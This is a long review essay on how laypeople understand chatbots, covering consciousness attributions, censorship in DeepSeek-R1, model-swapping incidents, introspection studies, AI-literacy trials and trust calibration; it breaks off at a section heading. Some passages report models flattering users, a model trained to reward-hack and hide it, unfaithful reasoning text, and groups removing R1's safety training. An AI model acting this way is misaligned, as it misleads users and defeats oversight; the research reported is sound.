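Most specialists think there is little or no evidence that today's chatbots are conscious, according to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026). This does not mean they know that chatbots are not conscious. The review article *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a field dominated by uncertainty. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in a book draft of the same title, where he argues that the experts do not know and that society will not find out.

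One reason is that theories of consciousness differ on what to look for. According to global workspace theory, probably the leading scientific one, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, so that a person can reason about it and report it. Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's best-known advocate, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few changes.

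In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding something similar to a workspace, which they called J-space, in the middle layers of a language model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) agree that it resembles the human workspace in several ways but point to key differences, including in the model's anatomy and sense of self. Even a perfect match would persuade only people who accept the workspace theory of consciousness. We therefore can't mark "it's conscious" as right or wrong, but we can test the predictions about a chatbot's behavior that people base on that belief.

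### Treating a chatbot as if it had aims

A person can say that a thermostat is "trying" to get the room to 68 degrees, and correctly expect the furnace to run until the room reaches that temperature, without thinking that the thermostat feels cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. You assume that something has certain beliefs and goals, and you predict that it will act on them.

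The stance works well for many everyday uses of chatbots. Someone who tells a chatbot she is vegetarian and asks for a dinner recipe can treat it as a helpful assistant that now "believes" she doesn't eat meat. She will expect a meatless recipe and usually get one. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* considers whether such success is a reason to think the model really has beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued that explaining people by their beliefs and desires works so well that these must correspond to something in the brain.

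*Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that we can describe one system accurately at several levels. A calculator, for example, moves electric charge around and also adds numbers. So the common reply that a chatbot is only running an algorithm does not show that talk of beliefs is unnecessary. Even if a model had beliefs, in the sense of stored information that guides what it writes, it would not follow that it felt anything.

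The stance fails when people assume the wrong aims. Someone who treats a chatbot as a candid adviser expects it to object to a bad choice, yet nearly all the models Parikh tested agreed more readily once the user had stated a preference. The stance also fails when people assume a chatbot is like a human in other ways. A chatbot may write "I'll think about it and tell you tomorrow", but in an ordinary chat the model does nothing until the next message arrives.

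For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it a hidden goal in each conversation. Over a month, 22 adults chatted with it for about 75 hours in all. When Day kept pressing them about a subject, they saw more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. When it wrote that it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over, and one participant said, "It has a mind of its own."

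The participants were right that something was steering the conversation, because Day's instructions contained goals that affected what it wrote. But the researchers had chosen those goals, so anyone who explained Day's behaviour only by its own mind had missed where its aims came from. When Yun and colleagues revealed the goals in interviews, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Since the researchers built Day to have an agenda, we can't use the study to estimate how often people wrongly suspect other chatbots of having one.

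### Is it a mistake people can be blamed for?

A user who says "it thinks I'm angry" may not believe the chatbot has a mind. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of earlier research that found people regularly attribute beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none.

Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious". A company may imply it to attract customers. Replika, for example, markets its companion as an "empathetic friend", though one of its help pages says the companion is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer they think is expected, and a user may play along as people do with cartoon characters. Someone else may treat chatbots as conscious just in case, without judging that they are. Others sincerely believe it, and a few are deluded. Counting survey answers alone doesn't distinguish these attitudes.

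Peters then asks when an irrational belief in a chatbot's consciousness is excusable, using philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of epistemic innocence. A belief that the evidence does not support is innocent if it meets two conditions:

- It significantly helps the person to learn, understand or reason.
- No less irrational belief that would help as much is available to them.

One of Peters's examples is a novice who doesn't know how a computer could write such human replies and still believes the chatbot is conscious after an expert denies it. The belief explains what the novice sees and keeps them curious, while the expert's account makes no sense to them. A lonely or bereaved person may also have an excuse if feeling understood helps them think and giving up the belief would be very painful. A developer who knows how chatbots work has no such excuse, and neither does someone who keeps the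 belief because it makes chatting more fun. Peters also holds companies partly responsible, because making a chatbot seem more human makes it harder for users to reach a different view.

The second condition may be harder to meet than Peters allows. A novice could think, "It works as if it understood me", and use the chatbot just as smoothly without believing it was conscious. People already think this way about thermostats. Peters could reply that this way of thinking must first occur to the novice and seem plausible, which is less likely for someone in distress. He also accepts that delusions can do far more harm than good, so calling one innocent is no reason to leave it alone.

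According to Peters, people can sincerely believe that a machine is conscious without being irrational. People differ in how much evidence they require, partly because they disagree about whether it is worse to overlook a conscious being or to see one where there is none. Someone who applies their standard consistently and would change their mind if the evidence changed may hold the belief without bias.

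### "It only does what it is coded to do"

In *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of chatbots' apologies, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked people how far chatbots control, and are responsible for, what they do. The average answer was 2.5 on a seven-point scale. In explaining their ratings, 77 of the 195 people recruited (39%) described chatbots as mere programmed code, 60 (31%) pointed to the people behind the chatbots, and 59 (30%) said that a machine without consciousness can't be responsible. The main analysis covered only 162 of the 195.

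The question was about responsibility, so these answers are not full theories of how chatbots work. "The people behind them" also included users. One participant said that creators have to make good tools and users must not misuse them. Still, the "just code" answer resembles the belief of some respondents to Searchlight's survey that chatbots use prewritten scripts or hand-written rules.

A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which come from training and which nobody writes by hand. Programmers write the software that trains and runs the model, but no line of code makes ChatGPT recommend rice flour to someone with coeliac disease.

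The belief that a chatbot follows written rules is right about some parts of the product but wrong about how it composes most of its answers. Companies write rules of conduct and reward answers that follow them, and they put instructions in the system prompt. Both make some replies more likely than others, so a model can break a rule it usually follows. Software outside the model can enforce a rule more strictly, for example by blocking any reply that contains a particular phrase.

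The belief that a chatbot does only what programmers coded is a weak guide to what it will do. It implies that someone intended each odd reply, and that OpenAI could have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people by deleting the line of code responsible. The company instead had to restore an older model and look for the cause in GPT-4o's training.

People who point to the humans behind a chatbot have a better idea of who is responsible for its answers, though they may pick the wrong humans. Lin cites a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The humans behind an answer may include those at the business that deployed the chatbot as well as those at the company that trained the model.

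### Is there an uncensored model under the filter?

Some people imagine a chatbot as a neutral model with a removable layer of safety training on top that makes it politely refuse requests. Lin calls this view common but gives no figures for how many people hold it.

Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a layer on top of them. If a pretrained model would begin its answer to a political question with a refusal 2% of the time, and post-training raises this to 90%, the new weights contain no separate record of the old 2%. The developer may have kept a copy of the pretrained model, but that wouldn't be neutral either, because its training text reflects what people chose to write, leave out or take for granted.

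The belief is partly right, because some chatbots do have filters outside the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is censored both within the model and by software outside it. In DeepSeek's app, software on the company's servers monitors questions and answers, and interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan. A user who sees an answer appear and then vanish can reasonably conclude that something outside the model removed it.

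A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model still censors some answers, even though it runs without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek also trained the model under constraints set by the Chinese state, so some of the censorship is in the weights. If the neutral-core theory were right, the copy would answer freely without the filters.

Safety training like R1's can be partly undone without retraining the model from scratch. Lin describes groups that trained R1 further on factual answers to the questions it used to refuse, and others that found and removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both report models that refuse far less and have kept most of their ability. The theory is more accurate in saying that the company's influence can be removed than in saying that the model underneath is neutral, because the people who retrained R1 had to choose which answers to teach it.

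Some users try to get at a chatbot's "real opinion" with a clever prompt. If they ask ChatGPT to play an AI without rules and it writes something shocking, that reply is another output of the same model in a different context. It may show that a safeguard is weak, but it doesn't reveal a truer self. With closed models such as ChatGPT's, outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter.

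### Do companies secretly weaken or swap models?

Users sometimes complain that a chatbot has become stupider and conclude that the company has weakened it to save money. Chance alone will produce many such complaints, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot fails at 20% of programming tasks, and a user gives it five a day. It will fail at three or more on about 6% of days. If a million people use it this way, that will happen to roughly 58,000 of them each day.

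Sometimes, however, the chatbot really has got worse. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users could get bad answers repeatedly while others noticed no change.

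The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could exclude the most probable token when the model was picking the next one. All three were in the systems that run the models, so the answers could get worse without any change to the weights.

Users who said that Claude had got worse were right, and Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had missed the problem they were describing. Some thought the company was deliberately saving on computing. Anthropic denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that, but misdirected requests and stray Thai characters look much more like accidents than attempts to save computing.

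OpenAI had a similar problem when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A component chose which model answered each message, and Altman wrote the next day that it had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users had noticed a real drop in quality, but that drop did not show how good the new model was when the component worked.

In September 2025, people who suspected that OpenAI was switching models on them were right. Early that month, the company announced that it would soon send some sensitive chats, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Turley then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics. He said ChatGPT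 would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI had announced the plan, so the switching was not entirely secret. But a user who missed the announcement and did not ask could easily believe that GPT-4o was still answering. The motive in this case was probably not to save money, because a reasoning model writes out working text before it answers and so usually costs more to run. Saving money is a more plausible motive for giving GPT-5 users a smaller model when they reached their usage limit.

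Companies also replace models openly, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's free users in August 2026. Someone who missed the news may think the new model is a weakened version of the old one.

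## Where do these theories come from, and can explanation correct them?

When a chatbot changes its manner or gives a strange answer, users usually have to work out why themselves. Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Participants built their theories from technical terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", from trying chatbots out, and from comparisons with familiar objects. These theories shaped how they used the chatbots.

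Any of these can mislead. Someone who takes the "learning" in "machine learning" in its everyday sense may expect a chatbot to learn from each conversation. Databases are familiar and answer questions, which may be one reason a database was the most popular answer in Searchlight's survey. A study of people using an unfamiliar chatbot suggests that experience can mislead too.

### How 20 students made sense of Copilot

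For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students in London who had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Microsoft's Copilot. The students said what they were thinking while they used the version built into the Edge browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out.

Nearly all the students had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote as much as they could because they believed a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others split the task into several short prompts because they believed Copilot misses details in long ones. A third group wrote as they would to a person, expecting Copilot to respond like one.

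The students learned these strategies mainly by trial and error, but also from friends and social media. One had learned online to tell ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert on XYZ" before asking it to read her paper. She had searched for such prompts many times. Nobody mentioned using guidance from the company that made the chatbot.

When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, the students often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt, much as Bo and colleagues' novices did. They were right that wording affects the answer. But many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later if Copilot's sources hadn't changed, overlooking the element of chance in how a model picks each word. People who overlook it can learn the wrong lesson from trial and error. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question well 60% of the time, however the user words it. Of the people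 who get a bad answer first, 60% will get a good one after rewording, and they will probably credit the new wording.

The students' most common theory was that Copilot searches the web and summarises the results. This was close to the truth, since Copilot ran a Bing search and gave the results to the model. The interface had helped by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while they waited. The students also agreed that Copilot favours popular information, but disagreed about what that means. One thought it took the top results from Google, another that it counted clicks, and a third that it learned which answers other users liked.

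They also brought assumptions from other products. Several suspected that companies could pay to have Copilot cite their websites, as they can for a place in Google's results. Yet they trusted the citations, which Seymour and colleagues attribute partly to the students' experience of academic papers. One student who asked about the drawbacks of thyme, the herb, found that Copilot had cited Sage & Thyme, a training course about talking to people in distress.

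The sample was small, young and mostly female, and participants used a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4. The study can't show how common these beliefs are. It also can't show which prompting strategy works best, because it did not compare the strategies' results.

### Asking the chatbot to explain itself

People can get a theory of a chatbot's behavior from the chatbot itself, for example by asking why it flattered them. None of Seymour and colleagues' students asked Copilot how it produced its answers, so this source may matter less than it seems. But some people do ask, as the writer Guinzburg did.

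A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence about its training, because training changes the weights without leaving the model a record of which examples or rewards changed them. The explanation may repeat what people wrote about chatbots before its training ended, or a self-description that its developer trained it to give. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" without inspecting anything inside itself. The question can also distort the answer, because chatbots tend to agree with their users, and someone who asks "Did they train you to keep me hooked?" has already suggested a theory.

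A chatbot can better report what is in its context window, which is how people learned of GPT-4o's "vibe" instruction. A chatbot with a search tool may also find the company's help pages. But in both cases it is reporting on text it has been given, which requires no knowledge of its own workings.

Researchers are still studying whether models have any such knowledge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies in training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us". When Claude adds two numbers, for example, one part of the model estimates the total while another works out the last digit. But if a user asks how it did the sum, Claude describes carrying the one, the method taught in school.

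Lindsey tested whether models can notice changes to their activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. He recorded the activations for a concept, such as text in capitals, and added them to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt. He then asked the model whether it had noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes added details that Lindsey could not verify and suspects it made up, such as that the thought was "overly intense".

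A model could pass this test by detecting that something is unusual, without recognising that someone has tampered with its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried to separate the two by adding trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too. The researchers had no access to the inner workings of Lindsey's Claude models, so we don't know whether those models would have made the same mistake.

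Models do much better on some narrower tests. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave an open model nine short sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked which it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations found the sentence 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time even when it read those of an untrained copy of the model. The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model that can report it may still be unable to report anything else about its workings.

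The research closest to a user's question about flattery is *Introspection Adapters* by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained models to have particular habits, such as introducing errors when correcting spelling, then asked them about their behaviour. Three Qwen3 models of different sizes described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time. After extra training in reporting such habits, the largest model was right 77% of the time.

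Even this extra training may not reveal the reason for a habit. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. The model admitted 16 of its 52 habits, up from two before the extra training, but never mentioned that it was pursuing high scores. An ordinary chatbot hasn't been trained to hide its motives in this way, but a user who asks it "why" is asking for the reason behind a habit, which this model left out even when it admitted the habit.

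The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on models' access to their own inner states mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour appeared to use information that an outside observer lacked. In another, a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The working text that many chatbots now produce before answering is also an unreliable record of how they reached the answer. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of cases. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people also misreport their reasons, so a confident explanation from a person or a chatbot is poor evidence of the real reason.

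### Changing how people see a chatbot

A short description can change how people experience a chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues (2023) had 310 people try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

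MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports on groups of people who read different descriptions of the same chatbots. Of those who read that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those who read that it had no motives and only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. People who read the caring description also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly.

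The descriptions affected the conversations too. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. When people thought it was manipulative, both sides became more negative. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, and current chatbots are far more capable than either. People with a mistaken theory can therefore elicit replies that seem to confirm it, so using the chatbot more won't always correct them.

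*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* tested longer explanations on 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. In November 2024, participants were assigned to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator, introduction and basic account of how LLMs learn from data. The first then explained how an LLM generates text, presenting it as a machine. The second presented it as a tool and described what it is good for, and the third presented it as a companion with intentions.

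Participants rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities such as feeling tired hardly differed. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions that went beyond its content.

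The other two videos did not measurably lower these ratings compared with watching nothing. People already attributed few feelings to LLMs, which left little room for a reduction. However, compared with watching nothing, the machine and tool videos made viewers more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted. Trust in an LLM's answers was higher after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31).

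In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities have banned diving there.

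The companion video again raised people's ratings of LLMs' mental capacities, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* found no significant difference in the groups' overall reliance on Theta. Each of the four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time. People can evidently attribute more mental capacities to a chatbot without following its answers more often, at least on factual questions with nothing at stake.

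The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. This wariness is useful, but rejecting more inconsistent answers does not by itself make someone more accurate, because half of them gave the right verdict.

Using Theta also weakened some of the videos' effects. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after the questions gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them before. The tool group showed a similar drop. So using a chatbot can correct an inflated view, perhaps most easily when the chatbot contradicts itself as often as Theta did.

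### Does teaching people how chatbots work change what they do?

Some trials of AI-literacy teaching have measured behaviour as well as what people say they know. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how LLMs generate text, why they make mistakes, and how to judge and improve their answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

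Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. But their own ratings of how well they understood and used AI barely changed, and these ratings did not predict how well they did.

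The workshop combined explanation with practice, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The researchers also assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Other short courses have been less successful. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru that found no reduction in students' over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

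*Train Yourself as an LLM* by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed lesson on training. People played a 15-minute game in which they acted as a model going through pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers and RLHF. They picked the next word, imitated example answers and chose the reply a reward model would prefer, while the game showed their score rising or falling. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

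The chatbot's odds of success were 42% lower among people who had played the game. If that reduction applied equally to all three situations, the share who gave money (none of it real) for no stated reason would fall from 32% to about 22%. But the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Players also rated their AI literacy more highly than the control group did, but these ratings did not explain why they were harder to persuade. The game included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, which may have made players wary whether or not they understood RLHF any better. They also resisted the charity's request more, so the game did not simply teach them to recognise bad intentions.

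A short warning can help protect people against political persuasion by chatbots, even if it doesn't explain how the models are trained. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which chatbots argued against participants' political views. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that the LLMs' answers may be selective.

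Without the warning, people's views moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the chatbot argued for. The warning reduced this movement by about half, although the estimate in points was a smaller reduction, of about two points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

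This warning corrects the mistaken assumption that a chatbot always tries to give a balanced answer. The warning was true of every chatbot in the experiments, so we can't tell whether it would make people resist accurate information from an honest chatbot.

None of these trials reports whether people who believed that chatbots retrieve answers from a database, or learn from every conversation, gave up that belief. None followed people for longer than two days. Feeling better informed is weak evidence that a person's beliefs have been corrected. In the first video experiment, people who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of LLMs' mental capacities than those who watched none, even though one video presented the LLM as a machine and another as a companion.

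## Do mistaken theories make people trust chatbots too much or too little?

Trust calibration is how closely a person's confidence in a chatbot's answers matches how often those answers are right. A user who is 80% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the two percentages were swapped, the user would be underconfident by the same amount.

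A person's confidence in a chatbot's answers can be right on average and still not help them tell good answers from bad. Suppose Ann and Ben each read 20 answers, 14 of them right. Each is 90% sure of ten answers and 50% sure of the other ten, so their average confidence of 70% matches the chatbot's accuracy. Of the ten answers Ann is 90% sure of, nine are right, and of her other ten, five are. For Ben, seven answers in each group are right, so his confidence doesn't help him decide which ones to believe.

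Researchers use two measures to distinguish such cases. To calculate expected calibration error, they group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The error is zero for Ann and 20 points for Ben. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ann scores about 0.74, and Ben scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

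Trust is also different from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. A student may copy an answer she doubts because she is in a hurry, or may check one she believes.

### How much do people say they trust chatbots?

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Each respondent rated their trust in various sources on two of six topics. The shares who trusted chatbots at least somewhat were 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health, 63% for elections and 38% for personal relationships. No more than 24% trusted them "very much" on any topic.

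Respondents trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts or online search, but more than they trusted social media or newspapers and television. The gap in trust between chatbots and search is hard to interpret now that search engines put AI answers above their results.

These figures probably overstate trust among the British public. The sample matched the population by age, gender and region, but its members had signed up to take online surveys, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite. People who used chatbots at least weekly had three to five times the odds of trusting them. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who trust them may use them more.

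The survey can't show whether people trust chatbots too much, because "somewhat" doesn't specify a percentage and nobody checked the answers respondents had received. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) offers some evidence of harm. In its survey of 500 American users, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a chatbot's information. 49% thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, but the published results don't show whether the same people made the mistakes.

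### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this on 301 Americans. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities, hidden from participants, that the models had assigned to their own answers.

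With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. These results don't show how much people overrate current chatbots, because the models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now obsolete, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time.

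In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Participants were more confident when an answer began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". They were also more confident after long explanations than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's own probability, people's judgements improved on both measures, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate.

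That remedy works only if the model's confidence is informative, and newer research casts doubt on this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were generally overconfident in their answers, right or wrong. They gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being right when a user had supplied them, but up to a 60% chance when the answers were their own. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of guessing a writer's age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong. A user who assumes that "I'm certain" reflects the evidence may therefore trust the wrong answers.

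People might still learn from experience which chatbots to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

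When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, participants' trust did not appear to depend on the assistant's accuracy. The wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, which was not a significant difference.

Even feedback did not always protect participants. On the last question of the first experiment, which they had been unsure about, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of them, compared with about 40% expected by chance, although they had just seen it make four mistakes. They knew it was often wrong but could not tell whether it was making errors or following instructions to mislead them. The researchers had told it to argue for the wrong answers as persuasively as it could, so it was far worse than an ordinary chatbot.

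In everyday use, people get feedback when they happen to catch a mistake. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who had all noticed misleading answers. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (47%), while 16% reported fabricated stories. After noticing these problems, 54% used ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

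People can keep using a chatbot after it fails them without trusting it too much. The researchers also interviewed 12 of these users in early 2024. Three had kept using ChatGPT as before because they gave it simple tasks in which mistakes were easy to spot. Eight had used it less for the kind of task it had failed at, as well-calibrated users would if the failure was typical.

### Does the lookup theory lead to overtrust?

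People who think a chatbot looks up its answers have reason to believe an exact date or a complete reference, and to take any answer as a sign that the information exists. This can lead them to trust the chatbot too much, especially on obscure subjects.

Some evidence suggests that people overtrust chatbots that really do search, as with the Copilot users who trusted citations without checking them. But in an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Explanations increased reliance on both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the answer. Links may help readers who open them but mislead those who take the presence of a link as proof.

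These experiments did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot was looking things up. Zhan and colleagues asked their interviewees how ChatGPT worked, and four described something like a tool that mines or scrapes the internet, though their accounts also mentioned prediction. Over time, two of the four came to trust ChatGPT more, one came to trust it less and one did not change. Four people are too few to show how this theory affects trust, but it did not stop one of them from trusting ChatGPT less.

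### What happens when people judge a chatbot like a person?

If a person can solve differential equations, they can almost certainly add, but the same inference can fail with a chatbot. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to the next. They asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 pairs of judgements on 79 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law.

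For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to the first did not change people's expectations about the second. When it did, the new expectations could be badly wrong. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly calculated how much of their income people spend, which raised expectations that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed at that. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle and failed on an almost identical one.

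A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it nothing else, so it makes no mistakes. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Its user sees it solve the multivariable problems, wrongly assumes it can solve the single-variable ones, and gives it all three kinds in equal numbers, so a third of its answers are wrong.

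Vafa and colleagues found some sign of this in real models. They used a program trained on the survey to predict people's expectations of eight models, then scored each model by how well those expectations matched its performance. GPT-4 scored best when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally. It scored worst when misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, but its score of 0.379 was close to the best model's 0.392. All eight models are now old, so this ranking is mainly of historical interest.

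Generalising in this way can also make people trust chatbots too little. The program predicted that people would change their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colours would be more likely than a right one to change expectations about advanced chemistry. Someone who sees a chatbot make a silly mistake may conclude that it can't do serious mathematics, although AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open.

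The study did not test whether people saw the model as human-like, or compare their judgements of it with judgements of a person. It is therefore evidence that people generalise wrongly, but not that seeing chatbots as human causes this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also reports evidence that people may struggle to apply what they learn about a chatbot's successes and failures in one subject to another.

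### Does "just autocomplete" lead to undertrust?

People who believe that a chatbot can't reason because it predicts words have little reason to ask it for a proof or to believe one it gives. This theory is therefore likely to make them trust chatbots too little on difficult problems.

Evidence of undertrust is scarce partly because researchers have mostly looked for overtrust. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a common definition of overreliance, accepting incorrect recommendations. Measuring undertrust requires counting how often people reject correct ones. Steyvers and colleagues provide a rough indication. Participants chose a different answer from the model's on 18% of the exam questions. On those questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so they would have done slightly better by following it.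 The study did not ask whether they thought of the model as autocomplete.

Three of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees held a similar theory, that ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds coherent whether or not it is true. Two of them had come to trust it less. One of these two, a marketing manager, had asked for leading thinkers in her field and received a mixture of real and invented names. She was also one of the four who described ChatGPT as a tool that mines the internet, so she evidently combined the two theories. Her loss of trust was a reasonable response to a real failure and doesn't show that she trusted ChatGPT too little.

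The third, a solicitor, had a fairly accurate theory and checked almost every reply. But he admitted that on unfamiliar subjects, where he lacked the knowledge to use his theory, he would accept ChatGPT's answer as the truth.

### When a chatbot agrees or changes its answer

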